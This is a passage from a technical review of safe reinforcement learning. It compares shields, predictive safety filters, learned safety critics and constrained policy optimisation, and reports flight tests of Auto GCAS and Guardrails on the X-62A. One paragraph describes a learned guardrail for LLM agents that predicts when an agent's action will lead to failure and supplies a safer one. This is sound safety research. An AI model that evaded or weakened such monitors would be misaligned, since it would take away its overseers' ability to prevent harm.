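The first term is the estimated chance of staying in the set from step $j$ onwards. The second lowers the estimate where data is scarce. $\sigma_j$ measures how little information the data provides about that state and action, and $\beta_j$ sets the degree of caution. The algorithm removes every state where $p_0$ is below $1-\epsilon$, then repeats the calculation on the smaller set until there are no more states to remove.

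The resulting set isn't certified yet. The algorithm picked it because it looked safe in one dataset, and some states will have looked safe by luck. Hashimoto and colleagues therefore test the finished set once on fresh data and use it only if it passes. The policy that collects the fresh data must not depend on the learner or the current shield, so it needs separate protection, such as the original small safe set.

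The experiment tested the method on a modified version of Mountain Car, a standard task in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. The car had to stay within position and speed limits, and each training run lasted 4,000 steps.

| Learning algorithm | Runs without a violation | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| DQN, no shield | 9 of 30 | 23 of 30 |
| DQN, with shield | 30 of 30 | 28 of 30 |
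| SARSA, no shield | 9 of 30 | 23 of 30 |
| SARSA, with shield | 30 of 30 | 20 of 30 |

The improvement in safety is large, but 30 clean runs are compatible with a failure chance of almost 10% per run. The researchers also tuned the degree of caution by hand instead of setting it from the theory, so the experiment doesn't test the stated confidence level. Their training procedures are written for $N=1$, so $\epsilon$ is a risk per step that builds up over a run. The method also divides the states into a grid, which here had 6,000 points for two variables, so like other grid methods it scales poorly as variables are added.

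### Allowing a fixed amount of risk

Sometimes the model is right but the system is unpredictable. If every route carries a small chance of a crash, a shield that allows no risk leaves the learner with almost no actions. A common answer is to block an action only if it raises the risk by more than a set amount. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) points out that this doesn't limit the risk of the whole run, because individually acceptable risks can add up to an unacceptable total.

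When the limit on failure applies to the whole run, it can be proved that no shield is perfect. For example, a system might move from its starting state to one of two other states with equal probability. In both, the policy can choose a safe action or one that leads to certain failure. If the limit on failure is 50%, a policy that takes the dangerous action in only one of the two states meets it exactly, so an ideal shield would not interfere. But a policy that takes the dangerous action in both states always fails. Each run reaches only one of the two states, so when the policy chooses the dangerous action there, the shield has no information about what it would have done in the other. The shield therefore either blocks some safe policies or allows an unsafe one.

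This problem doesn't arise when the limit is zero, which is why Alshiekh and colleagues could prove that their shield was both safe and no stricter than necessary.

Heck and colleagues solve this by deciding in advance how to allocate the allowed risk. Their shield at first permits only the safest actions. It then goes through records of the actions the policy would have taken without the shield, and permits each one if the total risk of everything permitted so far stays within the limit. It can use old logs or learn from each new episode. It may update only between episodes, because Heck and colleagues prove that updating at every step could let unsafe policies through.

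The table shows results for a simulated delivery drone whose policy ignored safety and crashed in 24% of runs without a shield.

| Shield | Crashes, limit 5% | Actions allowed | Crashes, limit 20% | Actions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allows no avoidable risk | 0% | 20.7% | 0% | 20.7% |
| Judges each action separately | 0.1% | 21.1% | 24.0% | 100% |
| Learns from each episode | 4.9% | 25.4% | 16.0% | 53.8% |
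| Built from logs | 5.0% | 25.9% | 20.0% | 65.6% |

The shield that checked each action separately was almost as strict as the zero-risk shield under one limit and did nothing under the other. The new shields used the permitted risk to give the policy more freedom. They were not always better, because for a drone that acted at random they allowed hardly anything more than the zero-risk shield did.

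The guarantee also requires a complete and correct model, including every probability. The limit applies to each run, so a learner that trains for 1,000 episodes under a 5% limit may crash about 50 times. That may be acceptable for a cheap robot, but it is much weaker than a guarantee of no crashes.

### When the safeguard misjudges the state

Even with a correct model of the car, the safeguard can brake too late if it overestimates the distance to the wall. If the measurement error has a known limit, the safeguard can brake earlier to allow for it. But many robots detect obstacles with neural networks, whose errors have no known limit.

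In *Perceive With Confidence*, Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2024) estimate such a limit for a four-legged robot that finds chairs with a depth camera. The detector draws a box around each object, and the method enlarges the boxes by a fixed amount. They choose this amount using a few hundred example rooms with known object positions. For each room, they find the smallest enlargement that makes the boxes cover every object from every position the robot might take. They then pick a value large enough for the desired share of rooms. This technique, called *conformal prediction*, works for any detector as long as new rooms resemble the example rooms.

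The method suits a changing policy because it accounts for the detector's errors from every position. A simpler calibration would average the errors over the positions that one policy visits, but a different policy would see the chairs from other angles, where the detector may do worse. Even adding the enlarged boxes changes the robot's route, which changes the views on which its safety depends.

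For a safety rate of 85%, the worst-position method enlarged the boxes by 0.73 m and the averaging method by only 0.02 m. In 30 real arrangements of chairs, the robot stayed safe in 90% of trials with the larger boxes but hit a chair in half of the trials with the smaller ones. An extra 0.73 m would block many gaps, so the robot combines its views as it moves and treats a place as occupied only if it is marked that way in every view so far.

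The guarantee covers a whole trip through a new room, however many steps it takes, but the risk of an accident accumulates over several rooms. If each trip had exactly an 85% chance of being safe, a robot would get through ten new rooms without an accident only about one time in five. The method also assumes that nothing in the room moves.

### Replacing the safe set with a neural network

Exact safe sets are impractical beyond about six variables, but a neural network can estimate the safety of a state without a grid. The network learns by reinforcement learning, but with the distance to failure in place of the reward. If $\ell(s)$ is that distance, negative inside the failure set, a common training rule is

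$$Q(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(s') + \gamma \min\Big\{\ell(s'),\ \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\Big\},$$

where $s'$ is the next state. When $\gamma$ is close to 1, $Q(s,a)$ has roughly the same meaning as in the racing filter: how close the system will come to failure after action $a$, at best. The safeguard accepts an action if $Q$ is positive. If not, it takes the action with the highest $Q$, so one network serves as both the check and the fallback.

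The factor $\gamma$ makes the training converge, but it also makes distant danger count for less. The car that is 8 m from a wall at 10 m/s needs 10 m to stop. With ten steps a second and $\gamma = 0.9$, the rule gives this state a value of about +2.2 m under full braking, so the safeguard would treat it as safe. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the value is −1.4 m, which at least has the correct sign. These values assume perfect training. A real network adds errors, and nothing in the method limits how large they are or where they occur. In the tests by Oh and colleagues, a filter that relied on such a network allowed some violations.

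Pandya, Bland and colleagues, in *From Refusal to Recovery* (2026), apply the same rule to agents built on large language models. The usual guardrail blocks text that looks harmful, but refusing to act can itself be dangerous, for example when the agent is steering a car towards an obstacle. They trained a small language model to predict whether an action will eventually lead to a failure, such as a collision or an overspent budget, and to supply a safer action if so. They tested it in simulation with an agent that steers a car from a written description of the road, one that shops online within a budget, and one that advises a human driver. They report that it predicted failures more accurately than guardrails trained on indirect signs of danger, without making the agents worse at their tasks. It can protect different agents without access to their inner workings, but like other learned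 value functions it provides no hard guarantee.

### Learning the model as well

If no model exists, a safeguard can learn one. Goodall and Belardinelli (2024), in *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments*, use a *world model*, a neural network that learns to predict the robot's next camera images and whether a violation will occur. Before each action, the safeguard uses this network to simulate several possible futures under the current policy. If too many contain a violation, a second policy, trained only to avoid violations, takes over.

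They prove that the estimated risk is within $\epsilon$ of the true risk, with probability $1-\delta$, if the safeguard simulates at least

$$m \ge \frac{2}{\epsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

futures. For an error of at most 0.1 with 99% confidence, this takes about 1,060 simulations. The harder condition concerns the model. In every state, the difference between its predictions and reality, measured by a standard quantity called the KL divergence, must be at most $\epsilon^2/(2n^2)$, where $n$ is the number of steps it looks ahead. For the same error and 20 steps, that is about 0.00001. Goodall and Belardinelli acknowledge that this may hold only once the learner has explored all the states sufficiently, though the states relevant to safety may be enough. Either way, the learner may have to visit dangerous states before the safeguard can reliably keep it out of them.

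The tests used three simulated navigation tasks with camera images as input. The baseline was the same world model trained with an adaptive penalty for violations and no shield.

| Task | Violations, shield | Violations, penalty only | Return, shield | Return, penalty only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 9,354 | 24,996 | 17.3 | 19.2 |
| PointGoal2 | 29,720 | 52,157 | 10.6 | 15.8 |
| CarGoal1 | 11,423 | 28,639 | 8.9 | 11.2 |

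The shield cut violations by 43% to 63% but also lowered performance. In the first task, the controller still committed about one violation per hundred frames of training. Such a shield is useful in a simulator, or on a robot that can bump into things harmlessly, but it doesn't provide the kind of protection that the induction proof does.

### Does safety depend on training again?

The risk from a learned safeguard depends on which part is learned. A learned fallback doesn't make the safeguard unsafe if the safeguard simulates it with a trusted model before relying on it. An untrained fallback will usually fail the simulation, so the safeguard will block more actions, but it won't approve a dangerous one. Bastani's method works this way, and so does the rollout-based filter of Oh and colleagues, which had no violations.

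The simulation restores the guarantee only if the model covers whatever the real system might do and the simulated path ends in a region with its own proof of safety. The safeguard must also simulate the fallback policy. In their world-model method, Goodall and Belardinelli simulate the policy that is learning the task, not the fallback. The method therefore doesn't check that the fallback can still rescue the system when it takes over, and they say that safety then depends on the fallback having converged.

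When the model or value function is learned, safety again depends on training. A safeguard that learns alongside the policy has the least data at the start, when the policy is at its worst. Fisac and colleagues' approach reduces this problem by starting with cautious assumptions and relaxing them as data comes in. But someone still has to know which assumptions are cautious enough, and a robust safe set requires the same knowledge.

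A designer can also train the safeguard first, in a simulator, and then freeze it. Later changes to the task policy then leave the safeguard unchanged, but they can affect which of its errors matter. A policy that improves by trial and error will tend toward any high-reward state that the safeguard wrongly rates as safe, and such states may be rare in the data used to train or test the safeguard.

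Testing the frozen safeguard gives limited assurance. A tester needs about 30,000 runs without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the chance of failure is below 1 in 10,000 per run. Those runs test the safeguard only in combination with the policy running at the time, which the next training update replaces.

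## What has been shown on real machines?

The US Air Force has had a safeguard of this kind in service since 2014, but it guards a human pilot rather than a learned controller. Learned policies have flown a fighter jet under a cruder safeguard, which hands the aircraft to a human when something goes wrong. Engineers have tested a filter backed by a mathematical proof on the same jet, but with a human at the controls.

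### Ground collision avoidance on fighter jets

A pilot in a hard turn can pass out as blood drains from the brain. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, flying a working aircraft into the ground accounts for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, is meant to prevent these crashes.

Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* describes an aircraft safety system that resembles model predictive shielding with one fixed fallback. The system predicts the aircraft's path from its GPS position and altitude and compares the path with a stored terrain map. If a crash is close, it prompts the pilot to act. If the pilot doesn't, it rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up at 5 g (five times the force of gravity) and then returns control.

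In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn. Hobbs and colleagues report that his F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds before Auto GCAS recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Lockheed Martin says the pilot regained consciousness during the recovery and pulled up harder himself. According to Shapiro, he had been less than four seconds from death, so he would probably have woken too late without the system.

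Shapiro lists the requirements for Auto GCAS in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions. For safeguards in general, Hobbs and colleagues put safety first and closeness to the proposed action second. Preventing collisions probably comes last for Auto GCAS because fighter pilots often fly low on purpose and would not tolerate a system that kept interrupting them. The system therefore waits until the last moment and then takes over completely.

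The "do no harm" requirement also means that the pilot must be able to intervene, as *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (2025) explains. This breaks the induction proof's assumption that every command goes through the safeguard. A pilot who overrides Auto GCAS can still hit the ground, however good the system's model is.

The evidence for the system is mostly its record. By autumn 2010, it had made 1,670 automatic recoveries in 103 test flights without a failure. Even if those recoveries were a fair sample of real emergencies, they would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 1 in 560. Lockheed Martin credits the system with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots in service, but that figure doesn't show how often it intervened needlessly. The US Navy plans to begin installing it on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according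 to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS*.

Shapiro reports that the technology worked by the early 1990s, long before it entered service, but the Air Force halted the programme because of an accident study. In 2003 Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, found that the study hadn't related the accidents to hours flown, and his corrected figures revived the programme.

In 2017, the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) demonstrated in flight a version that also prevents collisions between aircraft, but the lack of a suitable data link has delayed it. The system can locate the ground from a map, but other aircraft have to report their position, speed and altitude continuously. In an account written before flight tests planned for 2022, AFRL said that the algorithms were ready but that no data link was suitable for everyday use. The link used in testing was impractical to field, and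 a replacement needed high data rates and encryption.

### Learned policies on the X-62A

The X-62A VISTA is a modified F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses to test experimental flight-control software. In late 2022, the Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, let AI agents fly it. DARPA (2023) reports that four organisations flew different agents, with a safety pilot on board. One was the company Shield AI, whose *Autonomy for the World* describes extensive training by reinforcement learning.

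The aircraft's main safeguard dates from the late 1990s. The Air Current, an aviation news outlet, reports that the safeguard monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, a "safety trip" disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to the safety pilot. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, said that for a moment after a trip, things still seem to be getting worse, and then they slowly improve.

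The limits must therefore leave room for recovery. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control*, explain that experiments on the X-62A have to stay within a smaller range of flight conditions than an F-16 can handle. The safety pilot can use the difference to recover the aircraft, but nobody can prove how the pilot, who is the last part of the fallback, will react.

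The agents trained in simulation, but AFRL reports that engineers could update an agent with data from a flight and fly the new version within hours. It credits the safety trips for this speed. Edwards Air Force Base, where the school is located, reports more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 test flights. The Air Current reports that the trip system stayed the same when the aircraft received its AI upgrades. Gray called the agents "completely unproven robots" but said that every test had the lowest risk rating.

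Because the safeguard stayed the same, the engineers didn't need a new safety case for each version of the agent. However, the agents learned between flights or in simulation, not by trying random actions in the air. A safety trip would work poorly for learning by trial and error in flight, because it ends the attempt instead of correcting one action and letting the agent continue.

In September 2023, an agent on the X-62A flew a mock dogfight against a human in an F-16. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were little more than a second apart. An aircraft can be well within its own limits on speed, bank and g-force and still be about to collide, so such limits aren't enough for close encounters.

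The flights also exposed errors in the simulations. I-Connect007's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* quotes Ryan Hefron, who managed the programme for DARPA, as reporting no major problems but "some differences compared to simulation-based results", which he considered normal. Such differences may only lower a policy's performance, but they could cause a safeguard that relies on the same simulation to approve an unsafe action.

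In April 2026, an agent flew the X-62A using live data from an infrared sensor. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 intercepts of a real T-38 jet in eight flights. This is evidence of the agent's ability, but the company gives no figures on safeguard interventions. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* describes a parallel set of tests that month, which included a third-party agent and "enhanced safety rules" to keep autonomous vehicles within limits set by the user. Kohler doesn't say how the rules work or how often they intervened.

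### A proven filter on the same aircraft

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, report what they believe is the first flight of a control-barrier-function filter on a full-scale fixed-wing aircraft. They flew it on the X-62A in September 2024. The filter, called Guardrails, had to enforce limits on altitude and g-force and keep the aircraft out of restricted airspace while a human pilot tried to break these limits.

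The fallback is a level 180-degree turn. At each moment, the filter simulates this turn from the current state and records the smallest safety margin along the way. It also checks that the turn ends in a state from which the aircraft can safely continue. Call the smaller of these two results $h$. The filter then mixes the pilot's command with the fallback's:

$$a_{\text{exec}} = (1-\lambda)\,a_{\text{prop}} + \lambda\,a_{\text{fallback}}, \qquad \lambda = e^{-\beta \max(0,\,h)}.$$

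The constant $\beta$ sets how late the filter steps in. With $\beta = 1$, the fallback supplies 14% of the command at $h = 2$ and 61% at $h = 0.5$. At $h = 0$, the edge of the safe set, it supplies the whole command, so the aircraft does exactly what the simulation has shown to be safe. The proof relies on this. The usual barrier filter searches for the closest safe action, which takes a lot of computation for an aircraft model with eight variables. This filter avoids that search, but it changes every command, even far from the edge, although the change there is too small to matter.

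The turn's radius matters here in the same way as a car's stopping distance. At speed $V$ and bank angle $\varphi$, a level turn has a radius of $V^2/(g\tan\varphi)$, where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity, and puts a load of $1/\cos\varphi$ g on the pilot. At 200 m/s, a bank of 60 degrees gives a radius of 2.4 km and a load of 2 g. A bank of 75 degrees reduces the radius to 1.1 km but raises the load to 3.9 g. In one test, the aircraft banked to 75 degrees with the g-limit set at 4. The limit on g-force therefore determines how late the aircraft can turn away from a boundary.

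The pilot flew 14 test scenarios in five flights. In one, he tried to climb through a ceiling at 22,700 feet and then dive through a floor at 18,700 feet. In another, he flew at the edge of the restricted airspace and kept trying to roll towards it for about 25 seconds, while the filter held the aircraft parallel to the boundary. The longest described attack on several limits at once lasted ten minutes. The aircraft never crossed the altitude or airspace limits. Because the pilot was told to attack the limits, the tests don't show how often the filter would intervene in normal flying.

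Singletary and colleagues report a 100% success rate, but the aircraft did exceed its g-limit several times, by fractions of a g. The cause is easy to trace. In their model, the measured load $N$ follows the commanded load $u$ with a simple lag:

$$\dot{N} = \frac{u - N}{\tau},$$

where $\dot{N}$ is the rate at which the load changes and $\tau$ sets how quickly it responds. Under this equation, $N$ moves towards $u$ and never passes it. If the filter caps the command at 4 g, the load can't go above 4 g either. The real aircraft responds in a more complicated way and overshoots. The proof is valid for the model, but the model leaves out the behaviour that broke the limit. Singletary and colleagues suggest capping the command somewhat lower or using a better model of the actuators, the devices that move the control surfaces.

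The model also treats the aircraft as a point and leaves out wind and changes in airspeed. In some tests the aircraft lost speed rapidly, and Singletary and colleagues propose further limits to prevent this. An aircraft that has slowed down may be unable to make the turn that the filter uses as its fallback, because at half the speed a wing can produce only about a quarter of the lift.

The aircraft also bounced gently up and down near the altitude floor as control shifted back and forth between the pilot and the fallback, and the filter began to act fairly far above the floor. Giving the fallback more control near the limit would reduce the bouncing, but the team had prioritized leaving the pilot some control there. Singletary runs a company that develops this kind of safety software, so he has an interest in the results, though the paper reports these shortcomings openly.

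### Putting the learned policy and the filter together

The safety proof would be the same if a neural network replaced the pilot. The flight results would apply less fully, because a network may change its commands much faster than a person does. The actuators might then overshoot more than they did in these tests.

Engineers have planned and simulated the combination. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues analysed a proposed test flight called Have Leash, in which a learned policy would steer an aircraft into formation with a crewed one. A barrier filter would prevent collisions and keep the aircraft inside its test area. The safety trips would take over if the filter failed, and a safety pilot would be the last protection. They also describe a 2015 project that tested a conventional formation controller on the same aircraft, later renamed the X-62A. In that project, the aircraft's automatic collision-avoidance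 system only recorded when it would have acted, and the pilot was responsible for avoiding the other aircraft.

*Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes a simulation in which a filter guarded a policy trained by reinforcement learning. The researchers designed the filter with a simple model but tested it on a more detailed model of the X-62A, which was based on flight data and included time delays. This is a stronger test than using the same model for both because it can reveal errors caused by the simplification, though not effects that both models leave out.

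### Drones and miniature cars

Small machines allow riskier experiments. Before the jet flights, Singletary and colleagues tested the same kind of filter on a quadrotor flown by a human pilot. The filter's fallback was to stop the drone and move it away from the boundary. The drone was flying at more than 100 km/h and stopped without crossing a virtual wall.

*A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control* (2021) presents experiments with miniature race cars that had to stay on a track. The filter worked with human drivers and with *imitation learning*, in which a network learns to copy an expert.

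A race car often drives close to the limit of its tyres' grip, so the filter needed a detailed model of tyre forces. That model slowed the search, which limited how far ahead the computer could plan. To compensate, the researchers used a larger terminal set, the safe region where every backup plan must end. They computed it in advance, when time was less of a problem, for a range of bends of constant curvature.

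*Chronos and CRS* (2022), which describes a miniature car and its control software, includes a version of this filter with an extra penalty for sudden changes:

$$\min_{a_0,\dots,a_{N-1}}\ \lVert a_0 - a_{\text{prop}}\rVert^2 + \rho\sum_{i=0}^{N-1}\lVert a_i - a_{i-1}\rVert^2.$$

Here $a_{-1}$ is the last action the car executed, and $\rho$ is a simplified version of the weights in the original formula. Suppose the last action was 0 and the policy now proposes 2, which is safe. With $\rho = 0.1$, the filter executes 1.82 if the safety limits don't interfere, so it no longer leaves every safe action unchanged. But a motor can follow gradual changes more accurately than jumps, so the smoothing may make the model's predictions more reliable.

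### Which machines learned under protection?

The quadrotor of Fisac and colleagues is the clearest case of a policy that learned by trial and error on the machine itself.

| Machine | Controller | Where it learned | Safeguard | Basis for trusting it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-16 with Auto GCAS | human pilot | not applicable | automatic pull-up | flight tests and rescues in service |
| X-62A with AI agents | learned policies | simulation, with updates between flights | safety trips and a safety pilot | long use of the trips, room for recovery |
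| X-62A with Guardrails | human pilot | not applicable | blending with a simulated turn | proof for a simplified model, 14 test scenarios |
| Miniature race car | human driver or imitation-trained network | from an expert's example | predictive filter | safe region computed from a vehicle model, track tests |
| Fisac and colleagues' quadrotor | reinforcement-learning policy | in flight | Hamilton-Jacobi safe set | safe set for a disturbance estimated from data |

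None of these machines learned by trial and error under a hard guarantee. The quadrotor came closest, but its safe set depended on a statistical estimate of the disturbance. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues trained a policy with a filter in simulation, then used it to fly their small drone. Oh, Lidard and colleagues tested their racing filter with 83 people in a driving simulator.

Safety filters can work on hardware even when they rely on crude models. Singletary and colleagues cite earlier work in which filters based on greatly simplified models protected drones, four-legged robots and hopping robots. One such model treats a machine as a point whose velocity the controller can set directly. This can work if the machine's lower-level controllers follow the filter's commands closely and the filter leaves a margin for their errors. Setting that margin requires establishing how large the errors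 can get.

Flight tests alone can't settle that question for rare failures. Fourteen successes in fourteen tests are compatible with a failure rate of almost 20%. Hobbs and colleagues note that in commercial aviation, the probability of a catastrophic failure must be below about one in a billion per flight hour. Showing this by testing alone would take about three billion failure-free flight hours. A few flights can still reveal a wrong assumption, as the g-limit tests did, and a measured overshoot shows designers where the model needs a larger margin.

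## How does this compare with other kinds of safe reinforcement learning?

Krasowski and colleagues searched the literature on safe, verified and shielded learning and found 620 papers, but only 47 described methods with hard guarantees both during and after training. Most research on safe reinforcement learning treats safety as something for the policy to learn. Safe reinforcement learning methods work in very different ways, but they can be compared by when their safety claims begin to hold. A safeguard's claim holds from the first training step if its model is valid, whereas most other methods' claims hold only from a later point, which training may never reach.

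### Penalties and early termination

The simplest method subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever the system fails, but the size of the penalty is hard to choose. Suppose a shortcut earns a delivery robot 1 extra point but leads to a crash 1% of the time. A penalty of 50 lowers the robot's average reward by half a point, so the best policy still takes the shortcut. The safe route has the higher average reward only if the penalty is above 100, and a designer who doesn't know the crash rate can't work out that threshold in advance.

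A very large penalty can produce a policy that is safe but bad at its task. Sue, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter*, trained a simulated car with a forbidden circle on the shortest path to its goal. Over ten training runs, the unrestricted policy had an average return of 46.4 but avoided violations in only 1.7% of its test episodes. A large penalty made every test episode safe but cut the return to −2.1. Some loss was unavoidable because the circle blocked the direct route, but a learned filter tested on the same task was just as safe and had a return of 7.1.

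*Early termination* ends the episode at the first failure, so the learner loses all later rewards. If it earns 1 point per step and the discount factor is 0.99, a crash forfeits up to 100 points. Oh and colleagues describe this as a common heuristic. The method relies on later rewards being positive. If a robot loses a point per step until it arrives, it can lose fewer points by crashing early than by completing a long trip.

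Neither method guarantees safety, even after training. Krasowski and colleagues give several reasons. The designer may leave a danger out of the reward, the policy may fail in situations that did not occur in training, or the policy may learn to act safely without doing the task. The only evidence of safety comes from testing the finished policy.

### A budget for accidents

A *constrained Markov decision process*, or constrained MDP, separates safety from the reward. Besides the reward $r_t$, each step has a cost $c_t$, such as 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. The learner looks for the policy with the highest return whose expected cost stays within a budget $d$:

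$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big] \le d.$$

The designer can now state directly how much cost is acceptable, without having to guess how many points a crash should cost.

However, the limit applies to an average. Ignoring the discount, a limit of 0.01 collisions per episode allows a policy that crashes in one episode out of a hundred, or about 100 times in 10,000 episodes. It also allows a policy that drives perfectly for 9,999 episodes and hits a hundred things in the last one. Oh and colleagues object that this permits rare catastrophes, which are unacceptable in a safety-critical system.

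Discounting loosens the limit further. With a discount factor of 0.99, a collision at step 500 counts as only $0.99^{500} \approx 0.007$, so a policy that is certain to crash at step 500 would meet the budget of 0.01. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) shows that when a failure ends the run, the discounted budget limits the probability of failure averaged over runs of different lengths, with less weight on longer runs.

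A failure budget of zero would allow no failures, and Oh and colleagues note that their zero-failure requirement is this limiting case. But a learner without a model would still have to learn from experience which actions cause failures.

The usual way to solve a constrained MDP is the *Lagrangian method*, which turns the constraint into a penalty with an adjustable weight $\lambda$. The learner maximizes the return minus $\lambda$ times the cost. After each round of training, the program updates the weight:

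$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \kappa\,(C - d)\big),$$

where $C$ is the measured average cost and $\kappa$ is a step size. If the policy crashes in 5% of episodes, the budget is 0.01 and $\kappa = 100$, then $\lambda$ rises by 4. This removes the guesswork from the penalty, but the weight rises only after the policy has had too many accidents. Chow, Nachum and colleagues point out in *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (2019) that the method ensures safety once the policy has converged but guarantees nothing about the policies it produces on the way.

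### Constrained Policy Optimization

Achiam, Held and colleagues tried to make the claim hold earlier. Their algorithm, described in *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) and usually called CPO, checks the budget at every update. It uses data from the current policy $\pi$ to choose the next policy $\pi'$. In the form that *TRC* (2023) gives, with slightly simplified notation, each update solves

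$$
\begin{aligned}
\max_{\pi'}\quad & \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\pi'(a \mid s)}{\pi(a \mid s)}\,A(s,a)\right] \\
\text{subject to}\quad & C(\pi) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\pi'(a \mid s)}{\pi(a \mid s)}\,A_C(s,a)\right] \le d, \\
& \text{the average KL divergence between } \pi \text{ and } \pi' \text{ is at most } \delta.
\end{aligned}
$$

The *advantage* $A(s,a)$ is the extra return from taking action $a$ instead of the policy's average choice in state $s$, and $A_C$ is the same quantity for the cost. The fraction reweights the old data to estimate how the new policy would perform. This estimate is reliable only if the two policies are similar, so the last line limits the difference between them.

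Achiam and colleagues prove a limit on how far an update can overshoot the budget, which they describe as near-satisfaction of the constraint at each iteration. The update with the strongest guarantee would take steps too small to be practical, so CPO uses an approximation. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026), which builds on CPO, still describes CPO as bounding the worst violation at each update.

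CPO's claim therefore applies during training, but not to the untrained policy that learning starts from. It concerns each policy's average cost, not what happens in a single episode. Rare accidents are also hard to measure. If a policy crashes in 5% of episodes and the learner collects 20 episodes before an update, there is a 36% chance that the data contain no crash.

Wagener and colleagues add that such methods take a lot of computation and tend to be less stable than ordinary reinforcement learning. In tests by Oh and colleagues, CPO needed far more training to converge than the learners with safety filters.

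### Learned critics and Recovery RL

Another group of methods checks each action, as a safeguard does, but learns the check from data. The network that estimates an action's risk is called a *safety critic*.

Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues give the critic a partner in *Recovery RL* (2020). Their method trains two policies, one for the task and one for getting out of danger:

1. Before the task begins, the program trains the critic and the recovery policy on existing data.
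2. At each step, the task policy proposes an action. If the critic rates it as too risky, the recovery policy chooses the action instead.
3. The task policy learns from the action it proposed, and the critic and the recovery policy learn from the action the system executed.

This method is a safeguard in the general sense, and it can protect the learner from the first step of the task. How well it does so depends on the earlier data, because a critic can't be expected to recognise a danger that is missing from its data. The data therefore has to include accidents, and these happen for real during collection unless they come from a simulator or old accident records. Krasowski and colleagues class the method as probabilistic and warn that such methods sometimes fail to detect unsafe actions.

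Discounting causes trouble for critics too. A fixed penalty of 100 for a crash 200 steps ahead counts as only 13 with a discount factor of 0.99, so rewards earned before the crash can hide it. Sue and colleagues avoid this with a penalty that grows over the episode. Their critic receives between 0 and 1 point for each safe step and, on entering the failure set at step $t$,

$$-\frac{1}{\gamma^t(1-\gamma)}.$$

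At step 200 this penalty is about −746, or −100 when discounted back to the start. The safe steps before it add at most 87 points, so the value of a state is negative if failure is unavoidable and positive if the system can stay safe. A perfectly trained critic could separate the two kinds of state at zero.

Sue and colleagues say the guarantee no longer holds when the critic is imperfect, as real critics are. They compensate by raising the threshold. In the car task they tuned it to about 67, and the filtered policy was safe in every test. A Lagrangian method was equally safe, but its return was 2.8, compared with the filter's 7.1. A third method had a higher return, 13.4, but only 85.5% of its episodes were safe. The filter also worked with policies that had not trained alongside it, though one trained with PPO had violations in 1.2% of episodes.

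They then used the method on a soft silicone limb that bends when current heats its metal coils. As the limb followed a fixed sequence of commands, the filter had to keep it within 30 degrees of vertical. They trained the filter in a simulator based on random movements of the real limb. The simulator's typical error was about 15 degrees. The limb stayed within the limit only after they raised the threshold to 90, which made the filter very cautious. The filter needs no equations of motion, but training it safely still required a simulator.

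### Advantage-based intervention

Wagener and colleagues designed their method, SAILR, so that the learner is safe during training and the finished policy can work without the safeguard. It starts with a backup policy $\mu$ and an estimate $\bar{Q}(s,a)$ of the discounted probability of failure if the system takes action $a$ and then follows the backup. The backup takes over when

$$\bar{Q}(s,a) - \bar{Q}(s,\mu) > \eta,$$

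which means that the proposed action is riskier than the backup by more than $\eta$.

Recovery RL blocks an action when its risk is above a threshold, while SAILR compares the action's risk with the backup's. The difference matters in states where the backup is also likely to fail. Suppose the backup would fail 30% of the time and the proposed action 32%. A rule that blocks every action with a risk above 10% would hand control to the backup, which would lower the risk by only two percentage points. SAILR with $\eta = 0.05$ would let the learner act, because the difference in risk is only 0.02.

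When the backup takes over, the learner's episode ends with a reward of −1, even though the real system keeps running under the backup. An ordinary learning algorithm can then train the learner to avoid interventions without a constraint or a Lagrangian weight.

SAILR has two safety claims, which begin at different times. The claim about training holds for any policy, trained or not. If $\sigma$ measures how far $\bar{Q}$ may underestimate the risk from one step to the next, the discounted probability of failure is at most

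$$\bar{Q}(\text{start},\mu) + \frac{\sigma + \eta}{1-\gamma}.$$

Like a safeguard's guarantee, this bound doesn't depend on the policy's progress, but it only limits a probability and is hard to make small. With a discount factor of 0.99, keeping the added risk to 1% requires $\sigma + \eta \le 0.0001$. With $\eta = 0.05$, the bound exceeds 1, so it guarantees nothing.

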